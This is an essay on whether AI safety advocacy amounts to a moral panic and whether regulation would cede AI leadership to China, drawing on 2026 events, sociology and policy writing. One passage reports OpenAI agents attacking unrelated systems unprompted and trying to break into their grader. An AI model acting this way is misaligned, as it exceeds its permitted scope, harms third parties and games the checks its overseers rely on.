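# The charge that AI safety advocacy is a moral panic, and the argument that regulation cedes AI leadership to China

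## What the dispute is about and how it reached its present form

Opponents of AI regulation in the United States usually make two arguments together. The first is that public fear of AI is a moral panic, a surge of alarm out of proportion to the harm AI does. The second, the competitiveness argument, is that domestic AI rules would hand technological leadership to a rival state, nearly always China. Both arguments predate 2026, but they became urgent over the weekend of 12 and 13 September that year, when the heads of the leading American AI companies backed slower development and President Donald Trump rejected it.

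Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on a Saturday morning, Amodei (2026) asked AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He distinguished this "pacing" from a halt, since training would continue, with enough time for developers to make each model safe and for outsiders to confirm it. Mok (2026) recounts the replies in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI competes with Anthropic, wrote "Dario is right" an hour later. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at half past twelve, and in the evening Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, said that the direction was correct but the details needed work. Altman also promised that OpenAI, like Anthropic, would give independent evaluators the same access as an employee, in a post reproduced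 by Reece (2026) in *Pacing the frontier*. Mok thought the messages looked almost coordinated. He did not doubt that the worry was real, but noted that the companies also had competitive, financial and political reasons for what they said.

Trump responded on Sunday from his golf resort at Doonbeg in Ireland. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He acknowledged that guardrails were possible but named none, and he attributed the warnings to "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, was milder. He wanted some safety measures but did not want to "lose our edge" to China, and said "we don't need everybody to panic right now".

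By Monday the language was harsher. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) describes a live phone call in which Trump told Jensen Huang, head of the chip designer Nvidia, that the whole thing was "a hoax". David Sacks, an investor and Trump's former AI adviser, had already accused Amodei of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the firms they are supposed to govern.

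### What a moral panic is

The term "moral panic" comes from sociology. In 1964 and 1965 Stanley Cohen, then a doctoral student, spent bank holiday weekends in Margate and other English seaside towns, where two youth subcultures, the mods and the rockers, were fighting each other. He did interviews and fieldwork there, as he recalls in Vice's *Mods, Rockers, Folk Devils, Deviants*, and became interested in how society reacted to people who broke its rules. His book *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972) describes a recurring pattern. A condition, event or group comes to look like a threat to a society's values and interests. The mass media turn it into a stereotype, with a "folk devil" to blame. Editors, bishops and politicians take a stand, recognised experts offer diagnoses and cures, and then the trouble fades, or gets worse and more visible. A panic may survive only in memory, or it may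 lead to new laws.

Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda later listed five features of a moral panic: concern, hostility towards the supposed culprits, broad consensus, disproportionality, and volatility, meaning that the alarm rises suddenly and can vanish as fast. Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, treats disproportionality as the starting point for any such analysis, because a reaction is a panic only if it is larger than the danger warrants.

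A moral panic can concern a real danger. Garland contrasts two British and American alarms about children. The fear of satanic ritual abuse in the early 1990s seems to have had no basis, although people went to prison because of it. Ordinary child abuse was real and common, and it would have led to new controls even without the hysterical headlines. Calling an alarm a moral panic is also a factual claim, which can be wrong. Garland tells of Philip Jenkins, who has written several books on moral panics and set out to debunk the alarm over child pornography on the internet. After investigating, Jenkins concluded that the public was worrying too little.

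Garland also observes that people in a moral panic never describe themselves that way. Sceptics apply the term to them, and it has become a standard way to deflate an opponent in public debate. Garland adds that arguments over whether a reaction is proportionate are hard to settle, because the threat is often a potential one, with no record of past harm to measure it by. Most of what safety advocates fear from AI is a threat of this kind.

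The AI case also fits Cohen's pattern rather badly. His guardians of society agreed in condemning outsiders who had little power to reply. With AI, some of the loudest warnings come from people who build the technology, and the president is among the sceptics. Consensus, one of the five features, is therefore missing, and the charge has to rest almost wholly on disproportionality. In June 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen called the fear of AI a moral panic and placed it in a line of technopanics, which are moral panics about a new technology or medium.

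"Panic" and "hoax" are also different accusations, although opponents of regulation use both. A panicked person, unlike a hoaxer, believes the warning. Garland allows for a mixture, in which someone with something to sell stirs up an alarm that others sincerely feel. For example, the producers of Acid House records tried to provoke outrage about Ecstasy at raves because it was free publicity. Sacks's complaint about Amodei is of this mixed kind. It concerns Amodei's motive, and it could be true even if the danger were exactly as large as Amodei describes.

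### What safety advocates fear

AI safety advocacy is public argument for rules or restraint to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Amodei's essay names the main fears. One is misuse, where a person uses a model to carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. Another is loss of control, where an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it.

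The most prominent example in September 2026 was an incident that summer involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By Amodei's account, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, without being asked to. They also tried to break into the program that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei was alarmed because he thought a more capable swarm that behaved the same way might be able to take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

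The third fear is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. Amodei believed this had been speeding up progress since about the summer of 2026. It makes the other fears worse because AI systems' capabilities could grow faster than anyone learns to control them. Mok notes that fears of human extinction depend heavily on it.

Much of the public anger about AI in the 2026 election year was about jobs, electricity bills, and the farmland and water lost to data centres. Those complaints add to the pressure on politicians to act, but the charge of moral panic is not usually about them. A person can think them justified while dismissing the fear of runaway AI, or the reverse.

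### The kinds of rule

"Regulation" covers proposals that differ enormously in what they would cost. Six kinds come up most often.

| Kind of rule | What a developer must do | Time it takes from development |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish safety plans and test results; report serious incidents | Very little |
| Testing before release | Check a new model for dangerous abilities, or let outsiders check it, before customers get it | As long as the tests last |
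| Liability | Pay for damage that a model has caused | None directly, though a cautious firm may slow down |
| Licensing | Obtain a government's permission to build or sell a model | As long as the permission takes |
| Pacing | Keep the growth of capabilities below some limit | A good deal, on purpose |
| Full pause | Stop training models above some threshold | All of it, until the pause ends |

Advocates do not all want the same measures, and some have changed their minds. In January 2026, Amodei thought legislation should start with transparency, meaning disclosure requirements (SiliconANGLE, 2026). By November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sketched a law with risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable,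 so it is a misreading to quote him in support of stopping AI development.

The competitiveness argument is about time, so its force grows with the last column of the table. It is a serious objection to a pause by one country alone, but a weak objection to a duty to publish test results, unless the paperwork becomes heavy or the published material helps a rival.

The charge of moral panic, by contrast, is strongest against licensing, pacing and a pause, because a government that imposes any of these has already decided that the danger is large. Disclosure requires no such decision, and it would help show whether the alarm is proportionate. Liability costs a developer money mostly after harm has happened, so developers would pay little if the feared harm never came. Sacks himself appealed to liability in September, writing that companies frightened by their own models could slow down without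 anyone's permission, and had good reason to, because a seriously damaging cyberattack would expose them to enormous claims.

A politician who rejects "AI regulation" by citing either argument has therefore usually given a reason to oppose only some of these rules.

### From the pause letter to the White House Accord

The idea of slowing AI down reached a wide public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter. The letter asked AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Musk was among the signers (Grech 2026, *Dario Is Right*). The laboratories did not pause. Amodei still thinks the proposal made little sense at the time, because the models of 2023 were too weak for anyone to learn much from studying how they might go wrong.

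In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed it. The statement did not propose any specific rule, which probably made it easier for people who disagreed about much else to sign.

Federal policy reversed in 2025. Soon after taking office in January, Trump revoked his predecessor's directive on AI oversight and told his agencies to plan for American dominance in the field. Garekar describes the plan, which appeared six months later, as a blueprint for faster innovation with less federal scrutiny. From then on, anyone proposing federal AI regulation had to explain how it would affect the race with China.

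Pressure from inside the companies grew again in the summer of 2026. In July, 1,134 employees of AI laboratories signed a letter asking the American government to develop the means to control the pace of AI development, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). News of the Hugging Face incident followed in August.

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He announced on X that neither company was behaving responsibly, and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His first post received about 172 million views, according to X. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Coxon gave up his equity to leave, and quotes his explanation of what had gone wrong: "If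 you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners."

Anthropic's head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, replied that Coxon was correct about what people in the company believed. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and he conceded that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. His estimate is a personal judgement with no past cases to base it on, and Mok suspects that such numbers mainly confirm what listeners already thought. But the exchange made it harder to claim that only outsiders ignorant of the technology feared it. Two days later, leaving Dallas, Trump dismissed the fear of extinction outright, and that weekend the company heads made their statements.

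On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary document on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord creates no binding rules. The vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Amodei saw some good in the accord because it encouraged steps across the industry similar to the embedded evaluators he had proposed, but he went on to ask for legislation.

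### How the two arguments join, and how they come apart

A little arithmetic shows why the arguments so often appear together. Suppose a rule lowers the probability of some severe harm by an amount Δp, and that the harm, if it came, would cost H. Suppose the rule also costs C, counting both money and any lost lead over China. On a simple reckoning of expected costs, the rule is worth having when

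Δp × H > C.

The charge of moral panic is that the harm is unlikely or small, so preventing it is worth little. The competitiveness argument is that regulation would give up some of the country's lead over China. If preventing the harm is worth nothing, then giving up even a month of that lead is too much. Trump combined the two arguments in his answer at Doonbeg, saying that the things people warned of would not happen and that the lead was worth keeping.

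That conclusion follows only from the strongest version of the charge, that the danger is imaginary. If the alarm is instead out of proportion to a real danger, as it was with ordinary child abuse, the benefit of regulation is smaller than advocates think but still above zero. Rules that impose little burden would then still be justified, while more burdensome ones might not be.

A person can accept either argument without the other. Someone with no interest in rivalry with China might think fears of AI are baseless and oppose regulation because it wastes money. Someone else might think the danger is real and oppose American restraint for that very reason, believing that a less careful government would then develop advanced AI first. Amodei accepts much of that reasoning. He wants democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian states and supports export controls, the legal limits on selling advanced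 chips abroad. He disagrees with Trump about whether the United States can slow down and keep its lead.

The two arguments are in some tension when one person makes both. "Whoever wins AI wins" is plausible only if AI is powerful enough to decide a contest between great powers, and a technology that powerful could presumably do great damage in the wrong hands. The arguments are still consistent, because AI might bring decisive economic or military advantage without ever escaping human control. But someone who makes both has to explain why such powerful AI would stay under control, and AI's strategic importance is not a reason to think it would.

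## The case that fear of AI is a moral panic

A critic who calls the fear of AI a panic may mean that the fear is false, is exaggerated, or leads to bad law. To show that it is false, the critic has to explain why AI could not do what people fear. To show that it is exaggerated, the critic has to compare the alarm with the actual danger. The critic can argue that it leads to bad law without doing either, because legislators in a hurry can write a bad statute about a serious danger.

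Critics often make all three arguments together. James Lewis does so in about a page in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Lewis calls the existential threat from AI "nonsense with no basis in fact". He blames the fear on competition for attention online, where frightening stories draw bigger audiences than happy ones. He also warns that the many proposed norms for responsible AI would stifle economies if they became law. His evidence that the fear is false is mostly a list of predicted disasters that never came, such as a famine forecast in 1964. The list includes a 2019 prediction that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions, which Lewis counts as wrong because Covid-19 killed 7 million people over three years. But that prediction at worst exaggerated a real catastrophe, so it doesn't help show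 that the danger from AI is imaginary.

### Andreessen's essay

The best-known version of the critique is by Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the browser company Netscape and now runs the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The firm published his essay on its website, a16z, on 6 June 2023, a week after the Center for AI Safety released its one-sentence statement on extinction. According to *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* (Shin, 2023), he wrote it because he thought a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington and Brussels and was producing demands for new laws.

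Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, starts with the benefits. He argues that human intelligence produced science, medicine and a vast rise in living standards, so a technology that adds to intelligence should produce more of the same. He calls developing AI a moral obligation. On this view, delay also harms people, such as patients who wait longer for a medicine that AI could have helped to find.

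Andreessen writes that every new technology that matters, from electric lighting and cars to radio and the internet, has set off a moral panic. He cites Pessimists Archive, a project that collects old alarms about new inventions. He accepts that many technologies have had bad results, including some that did enormous good, and that a panic can start from "a legitimate concern". He does not conclude from this history that AI must be harmless. He objects that panic inflates the concern until serious problems become harder to deal with.

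At this stage Andreessen claims only that the fears are exaggerated. Pessimists Archive isn't enough to support even that claim, as the writer Alan Jacobs points out in his notes on Andreessen's text. Jacobs asks whether anyone has ever correctly predicted harm from a new technology and, if so, where those people are in the archive. Because it collects alarms that now look silly, it can't be used to estimate how often alarms turn out to be right.

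Andreessen makes a stronger claim about the fear that AI will kill everyone, which is that the fear is false. He calls it a "category error", which means crediting one kind of thing with a property that only another kind can have. He argues that animals fight to survive because billions of years of evolution shaped them to do so, whereas AI is mathematics and code running on computers that people build, own and control. He says it has no goals and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. He thinks people believe otherwise because of an old story about inventions that turn on their makers, which runs from Prometheus through *Frankenstein* to the *Terminator* films. If his argument works, the fear is unfounded however capable AI becomes, because greater capability would not make AI any more likely to want anything.

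Andreessen also calls the fear unscientific. He asks what hypothesis anyone could test, what would falsify it, and how people would know they were entering a danger zone. He says the usual answer is that he can't prove it won't happen. He thinks people who reason this way can justify almost anything. His example is airstrikes on data centres, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had proposed in *Time* as a last resort for enforcing an international ban on large training runs. Jacobs objects that Andreessen treats Yudkowsky as typical when he is about as extreme as AI's critics get. That is fair, but the question about testing is still a good one, because if no observation could count against a danger, legislators can't tell when a rule against it is no longer needed.

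Most later sections of the a16z essay are about other fears. Andreessen rejects the fear of mass unemployment as the lump of labour fallacy, the belief that there is a fixed amount of work to divide between people and machines. He also rejects the fear that AI will make inequality much worse, arguing that the owners of a technology get richest by selling it to everybody. He expects rules against harmful AI speech to grow into general censorship, as he thinks similar rules did on social media.

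He thinks loss of control is imaginary, but he accepts that misuse is a real risk. AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments, he writes, "no question". But he sees no need for new laws against misuse, because hacking the Pentagon and making a bioweapon are already crimes, and the police and the armed forces can use AI for defence.

### Patel's reply

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replied to the essay that Andreessen had not engaged with the argument about misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues something other than what its developers intended. Developers train AI systems by rewarding them for success at tasks, and the worry is that a capable system will learn to get its reward in ways the developers never wanted. This wouldn't require the system to come alive or hate anyone. Patel pointed out that the scientists who built the Chernobyl power plant did not want it to melt down.

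The toaster comparison is also less convincing now. A toaster does nothing until someone presses the lever, but by Amodei's account, OpenAI's agents launched the attacks in the Hugging Face incident without being told to. The agents may still not have "wanted" anything, but that would matter little to the owners of the systems they attacked.

Patel's reply addresses only the claim that the fear is false, by rebutting Andreessen's main reason for it. The reply doesn't establish how likely a misaligned system is to do great harm. Someone can agree with all of it and still think that the warnings are exaggerated, or that the proposed laws would do more harm than good.

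### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen's argument about law relies on the idea of "bootleggers and Baptists", which Bruce Yandle, an American economist who had worked on federal regulation, introduced in 1983. His example was the kind of local law that bans the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists support such a law for moral reasons, which gives politicians a respectable reason to pass it. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, profit because their legal competitors have to close for the day. This can happen without the two groups liking each other or even speaking.

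Andreessen applies the story to national Prohibition in the 1920s and then to AI. His Baptists are people who sincerely believe that AI may destroy humanity. His bootleggers are the heads of AI companies, who would make more money if regulation kept out start-ups and free open-source models. He thinks the bootleggers usually win. As an example, he says reformers wanted the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", but the big banks took over the reform and have since grown much larger.

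This is the strongest part of Andreessen's case, because it would hold even if the danger were real. He says explicitly that Baptists who are right can still end up as cover for bootleggers. Even a legislator who fully believed Amodei's warnings would have reason to check who gains from a licensing rule. The banking example is weaker than Andreessen suggests, since banks can grow after a law passes for reasons unrelated to the law.

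Andreessen also admits that exposing people's motives is not enough and that their arguments deserve an answer. But he stretches the term "bootlegger" when he says it probably fits anyone who gets a salary or a grant to "foster AI panic." By that standard, anyone who studies the danger for a living would be presumed insincere. So would investors in AI start-ups, who gain from fewer rules.

### How a panic is supposed to grow

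Andreessen asserts that panics recur but says little about how they start. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) describes that process for AI. Its account begins in June 2022, when the Google engineer Blake Lemoine said that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. ChatGPT came out that November, and the first news stories about generative AI were mostly about students cheating and copyright.

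The primer puts the turning point in February 2023, when Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* published a disturbing and now famous conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot tried to break up his marriage. The two open letters on AI risk followed in the spring, and in June *Time* had "The End of Humanity" on its cover. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues borrow an explanation from Patrick Grady and Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, who think that once the media notice a panic, outlets compete to print the most outlandish claim.

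Some people also gain from the alarm. Weiss-Blatt separates "Panic-as-a-Business", where campaigners say that all resources should go to preventing extinction, from "AI Panic Marketing", where a company shows how powerful its product is by talking about its efforts to control it. Her example of the second is a *New York Times* profile of Anthropic, full of employees' worries about doom, which appeared on the day the company launched Claude 2. The science writer Philip Ball goes further in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, saying that the AI industry itself has imposed the extinction story. Marketing can't be the whole explanation, though, because Jacob Coxon gave up his equity in Anthropic before he issued his warning.

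In their primer, Weiss-Blatt and colleagues list some signs of technopanic in a piece of writing: quasi-religious language about godlike powers or the end times, repeated allusions to *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*, and calls for sweeping controls on research that ignore the drawbacks of those controls. Most of these are signs of tone, and a person who had correctly spotted a serious danger might show several of them. Ignoring drawbacks is a more useful sign, because it is a mistake however large the danger is. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues also grant that AI can pose real threats and that many critics discuss them calmly. They argue that the fear is exaggerated and that exaggeration leads to rules that block useful inventions.

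Critics who call fear of AI a moral panic have one very good example in the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, who wrote in February 2023 that "panic is necessary". Garland observed that people in a moral panic are not expected to describe themselves that way, but Hoel was recommending alarm as a political method. He thought people cannot deal with a threat to their whole species without getting worked up and imagining the worst. This doesn't show that other advocates were doing the same, but suspecting them of it becomes less unfair.

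Other writers have proposed general models of such alarms. In 2015 Daniel Castro and Alan McQuinn, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, another Washington think tank, described a "privacy panic cycle" with four stages:

1. Trusting beginnings. The technology is new, few people use it, and hardly anyone is worried.
2. Rising panic. Privacy advocates raise the alarm, and journalists and politicians spread it until it reaches a peak.
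3. Deflating fears. People get used to the technology, see its benefits, and find that the worst predictions haven't come true.
4. Moving on. Most people take the technology for granted, and the advocates turn to a newer one.

This model implies that policymakers should wait, because a law passed at the peak of the fear will outlast it. But fear of AI does not follow the curve closely. Nearly four years after ChatGPT appeared, 63% of Americans in a Politico poll thought that AI had the potential to "destroy humanity". *AI Moral Panic Demands Leadership, Not Pandering* (Hammer, 2026) cites the poll as evidence of panic. Under the model, however, familiarity should have calmed people by then. A defender of the model could reply that people are used to chatbots but agents are new, so the cycle has restarted. That may be right, but if every new product restarts the cycle, the model gives no way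 to distinguish a panic at its height from a danger that is getting worse.

Amy Orben, a psychologist at Cambridge, blames researchers and politicians more than campaigners. In a 2020 article she described a "Sisyphean cycle of technology panics". A new technology becomes popular, usually with children, and people grow alarmed. Politicians respond but leave it to scientists to find out whether there is any harm. The scientists have no general theory of how technologies affect people, so they start almost from nothing, as their predecessors did with radio and television. Before they have a firm answer, a newer technology draws everyone's attention and the cycle starts again.

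Orben argues that science is too slow to tell in time whether the fear is justified, though sceptics like to cite her cycle as proof that the fears are baseless. Her remedy is better and faster research, so that policy doesn't have to wait a generation for it. An AI safety advocate could accept that diagnosis, but it is equally awkward for anyone who claims to know already that the danger is large or that there is none.

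### The arguments of autumn 2026

By September 2026, some of the loudest warnings about AI were coming from AI companies, which gave the critics more to explain. Hammer found it odd that industry leaders would add to the alarm, and suspected Elon Musk of wanting regulatory capture.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia suspected "ulterior reasons" too, though he said he didn't know what they were. His best-known line, that there was "a 0% chance", referred only to the prediction that the world would end by 2030. In the same CBS interview, reported by Hong (2026) in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, he called concerns about AI safety legitimate and said that developers should go "as fast as we can, but not faster than we should". He wanted companies to put engineers to work on safety and courts to apply existing laws. Hong also notes that Nvidia sells the chips that much of the industry runs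 on, and has become the world's most valuable company as demand for AI has grown.

Huang also argues that the warnings do harm. In an interview, Ezra Klein asked him about an estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that AI has a 10% to 20% chance of causing societal collapse. According to *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026), Huang answered that the number had no basis in research and that such predictions "are hurtful". He said, for instance, that they could discourage young people from going to college by making them expect AI to take the jobs they would study for.

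Huang and Hinton disagree less about the number than they seem to, since Hinton had told CNN in August that estimates like his were a "wild guess". But a lack of evidence for 10% is not evidence for a number near zero, and Huang offered none. His example of harm, a student who skips college because of AI, also involves a different fear. The student is probably worried about jobs, and could be worried without ever having heard of Hinton's estimate. Huang is still right that warnings do harm, and that a false one brings no benefit in return.

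In *Some of All Fears*, the technology writer Andrew Sharp (2026) makes the most specific case that the dangers of AI are being exaggerated. He calls anxiety about AI rational, but considers the ten days of argument after Coxon's resignation absurd and irresponsible. He thinks the public was hearing every piece of bad news in ominous terms and without qualification. He finds the Hugging Face incident interesting, but thinks that the agents' behaviour was not emergent (it had not arisen by itself), that safety organisations dramatised it, and that it did very little damage.

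Sharp then goes through the scenarios. Making a bioweapon that kills billions would be extremely hard in practice. Launching nuclear weapons nearly always takes several people, and even Russia's "dead hand" system reportedly needs a person to activate it. Most large banks keep offline backups, so an attacker could not wipe out their records. Sharp thinks forecasts of doom nearly always leave out such obstacles and assume that people will be helpless. He also recalls that in 2019 Amodei and others at OpenAI thought GPT-2, a weak model by later standards, was too dangerous to release.

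These are real arguments about the size of the danger, which Andreessen did not offer. But they have a gap, because Sharp tests each scenario against today's safeguards, while the people he criticises are worried about systems much more capable than today's. He also calls the fears of AI leaders "unfalsifiable", yet his best evidence against Amodei is an old alarm that did not come true. Amodei's newer warning, about a swarm of agents taking over the internet, also has a date, and by September 2027 it should be fairly clear whether AI agents have become that capable. Sharp can imagine agents that escape and roam the internet, scamming people to pay for their own computing, so his case does not rely on AI being as inert as a toaster. He doubts that such agents would have malicious designs, or that people would have no way to fight back.

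In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) also separates AI safety from AI doom. He criticizes forecasts like "AI 2027", a scenario that the blogger Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In one of its endings, a superintelligent AI releases biological weapons in mid-2030 and kills nearly everyone. Alexander has put the chance of human extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three. Pinker's distinction lets him reject the ending in "AI 2027" and still support work on making AI systems safe.

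Michael Lind's argument in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* (2026) is mainly about law, and the article's subheading is "Rushed regulation is bad regulation". Andreessen had made the comparison with Covid three years earlier, when he spoke of "COVID hysteria". Covid was a real danger, and people who think governments overreacted to it are objecting to the response. The comparison therefore supports the claims about exaggeration and bad law, but not the claim that the fear is unfounded.

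Lind wants the government to rely mainly on existing law, with changes where necessary. He notes that Donald Trump and Lina Khan, the antitrust campaigner who ran the Federal Trade Commission under Joe Biden, had both just endorsed a similar approach. Trump wrote that the existing criminal and civil justice system could deal with bad conduct. Khan wrote that law enforcers can already charge companies and their chief executives for releasing dangerous or defective products. Trump and Khan agree less than Lind suggests, because Khan also said that the government "can and must" pursue any new efforts while enforcing old laws.

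Lind's own reason is that "there is no 'one' AI". He thinks that both supporters of a comprehensive AI law and supporters of industry self-regulation mistakenly treat AI as a single technology. In his view, it is a tool with separate uses in medicine, commerce, communications and national security, and each needs its own rules. RealClearWorld's *Stop the AI Panic* (2026) adds that talk of catastrophe hinders this sort of regulation by leaving people to choose between AI that destroys everything and AI that saves everything.

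This works well for a diagnostic program that misreads scans, which a medical regulator can deal with, but less well for the dangers Amodei describes. The agents in the Hugging Face incident weren't practising medicine or selling anything, so no sector's regulator was obviously responsible for them. Criminal law also fits poorly, since it mostly punishes people for what they meant to do, and nobody meant the agents to attack. Civil liability fits better, if the harm is small enough for a company to pay for.

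The claim about bad law can also be made without calling fear of AI a panic. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an article in a Harvard law journal, argues that nobody can reliably predict where a technology is going, so an early statute will often aim at the wrong target while inviting biased enforcement and regulatory capture. It concludes that the law must not chase technology, however fast technology moves. A writer in *New Humanist* worries that frightened democracies will go further than passing bad laws, and will invoke emergency powers and suspend people's freedoms.

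Neither argument depends on the danger being small. But uncertainty about the future makes it hard to know how much harm waiting will do, and a legislator who takes this advice risks a serious mistake that cannot be corrected later.

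## The case that regulation gives China the lead

The competitiveness argument is that American rules would hold back only American companies, so it does not depend on AI being harmless. Donald Trump put it more bluntly on 14 September 2026, when he posted that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and that "the only one that is happy about it is China", according to *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed* (Chitwood, 2026).

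Trump's post is an accusation more than an argument. The argument behind it has four premises:

1. Leadership in AI brings power, whether military, economic or over the rules that other countries adopt.
2. Regulation slows the country that adopts it.
3. China will not slow down to match.
4. The American lead is small enough for the lost time to matter.

Suppose the United States is L months ahead, a rule delays American developers by s months, and Chinese developers slow down by m months in response. The lead afterwards is

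L − s + m.

China overtakes the United States only if regulation slows the United States, relative to China, by more than the current American lead. If that lead were six months and China did not slow down, a testing rule that delayed the United States by one month would leave it five months ahead, and a year-long pause would leave it six months behind.

The argument needs all four premises. If a lead in AI brings little power, the United States would lose little besides some sales and pride by falling behind. If a rule causes no delay, protecting the lead is no reason to oppose it. If China slows down as much as the United States, both countries reach the same point later, in the same order. If the lead is long, a rule can shorten it and still leave China behind, although a shorter lead might itself do some harm.

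### Four kinds of leadership

The subtraction above measures the lead as the gap between the two countries' best models. "AI leadership" often means something else, and a rule can weaken a country's leadership in one sense without affecting it in another.

| Leadership in | The leader is the country with | What could cost a country this kind of leadership |
|---|---|---|
| Models | The most capable models | Pacing, a pause, or long tests before release |
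| Computing power | The most advanced chips, and the electricity to run them | Limits on building data centres |
| Use | The AI that most people, businesses and governments rely on | Bans on particular uses, or limits on open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) |
| World standards | The technical rules that other countries copy | Staying out of the bodies that write them, more than any rule at home |

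Trump's post conflated two of these. *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) describes state lawmakers introducing restrictions on data centres at a record pace. In Pennsylvania, data centre developers must now make binding commitments on matters such as energy affordability to get state permits. Such rules could leave the United States with less computing power, but they place no requirements on AI models. A duty to test models before release may delay a model, but it doesn't stop companies from building data centres.

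The White House's *America’s AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with a statement by Trump that the country must achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) lists the plan's three pillars as innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security, so the plan covers nearly every row of the table. Nearly any rule seems harmful to a goal that broad, because nearly any rule hinders some part of it a little.

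### Why rules might cost the lead

The Action Plan's case for dominance is that AI could "reshape the global balance of power". Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, went further in September 2026, saying that if China pulled away in AI, "nothing else would matter". Pulling away suggests a large and growing gap, so his remark doesn't imply that a Chinese lead of a few weeks would be a disaster. Seth (2026), in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, reports a similar warning from Bessent in June.

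The best-known defence of the claim that regulation slows a country down is Vice President JD Vance's speech at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not "AI safety". Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists four priorities from the speech: making American AI the global standard, avoiding excessive regulation, removing ideological bias from AI, and helping workers. VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, quotes his warning that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". As evidence, Vance cited America's own record, crediting "an open regulatory environment" with encouraging companies to experiment and invest in research. He expected the United States to attract over half of the $700 billion the world would spend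 on AI in 2028.

The United States is a good place to start an AI company, but it also has plentiful capital, the leading chip designers and many of the world's best researchers, so we can't tell from its success how much light regulation contributed. Nobody favours excessive regulation. People disagree about what counts as excessive, and Vance's warning doesn't help anyone decide whether a month of safety testing does.

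The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, the Washington think tank behind the "privacy panic cycle", comes closer to explaining how regulation could give China the lead. Wooster (2026), in *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China*, argues that rules such as the Digital Markets Act, the European Union's competition law for large platforms, take engineers away from new products, while China's state-backed companies have "no comparable burden at home". Wooster writes that Meta spent 590,000 engineering hours complying with the law, the work of 355 full-time engineers for a year. Microsoft delayed its AI assistant in Europe because it was unsure what the law required.

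These costs are real, and a safety law would impose similar ones. However, Wooster is writing about foreign competition and privacy laws that fall mainly on American firms. The EU named five American companies as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act, which covered only one Chinese service. An American safety law could apply to every powerful model sold in the United States, including Chinese ones. Her remark about burdens in China is also doubtful, because the Chinese government regulates AI quite heavily, down to the data developers may train on.

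Brookings' *The global AI race*, written shortly before Trump returned to office, opposes new AI laws for much the same reasons as Vance, but concedes that reporting and compliance costs tend not to affect big technology firms and mostly drive out start-ups. Frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time, come mainly from big firms. If Brookings is right, these costs would reduce the number of American AI companies before they did much to weaken the country's lead in models.

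### Whether China would slow down

The evidence that China would keep developing AI even if other countries regulated it is mostly about its ambitions. Its 2017 national AI plan aimed for supremacy by 2030. Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026), a policy paper on competition with China, puts Beijing's spending on AI and semiconductors in the tens of billions of dollars.

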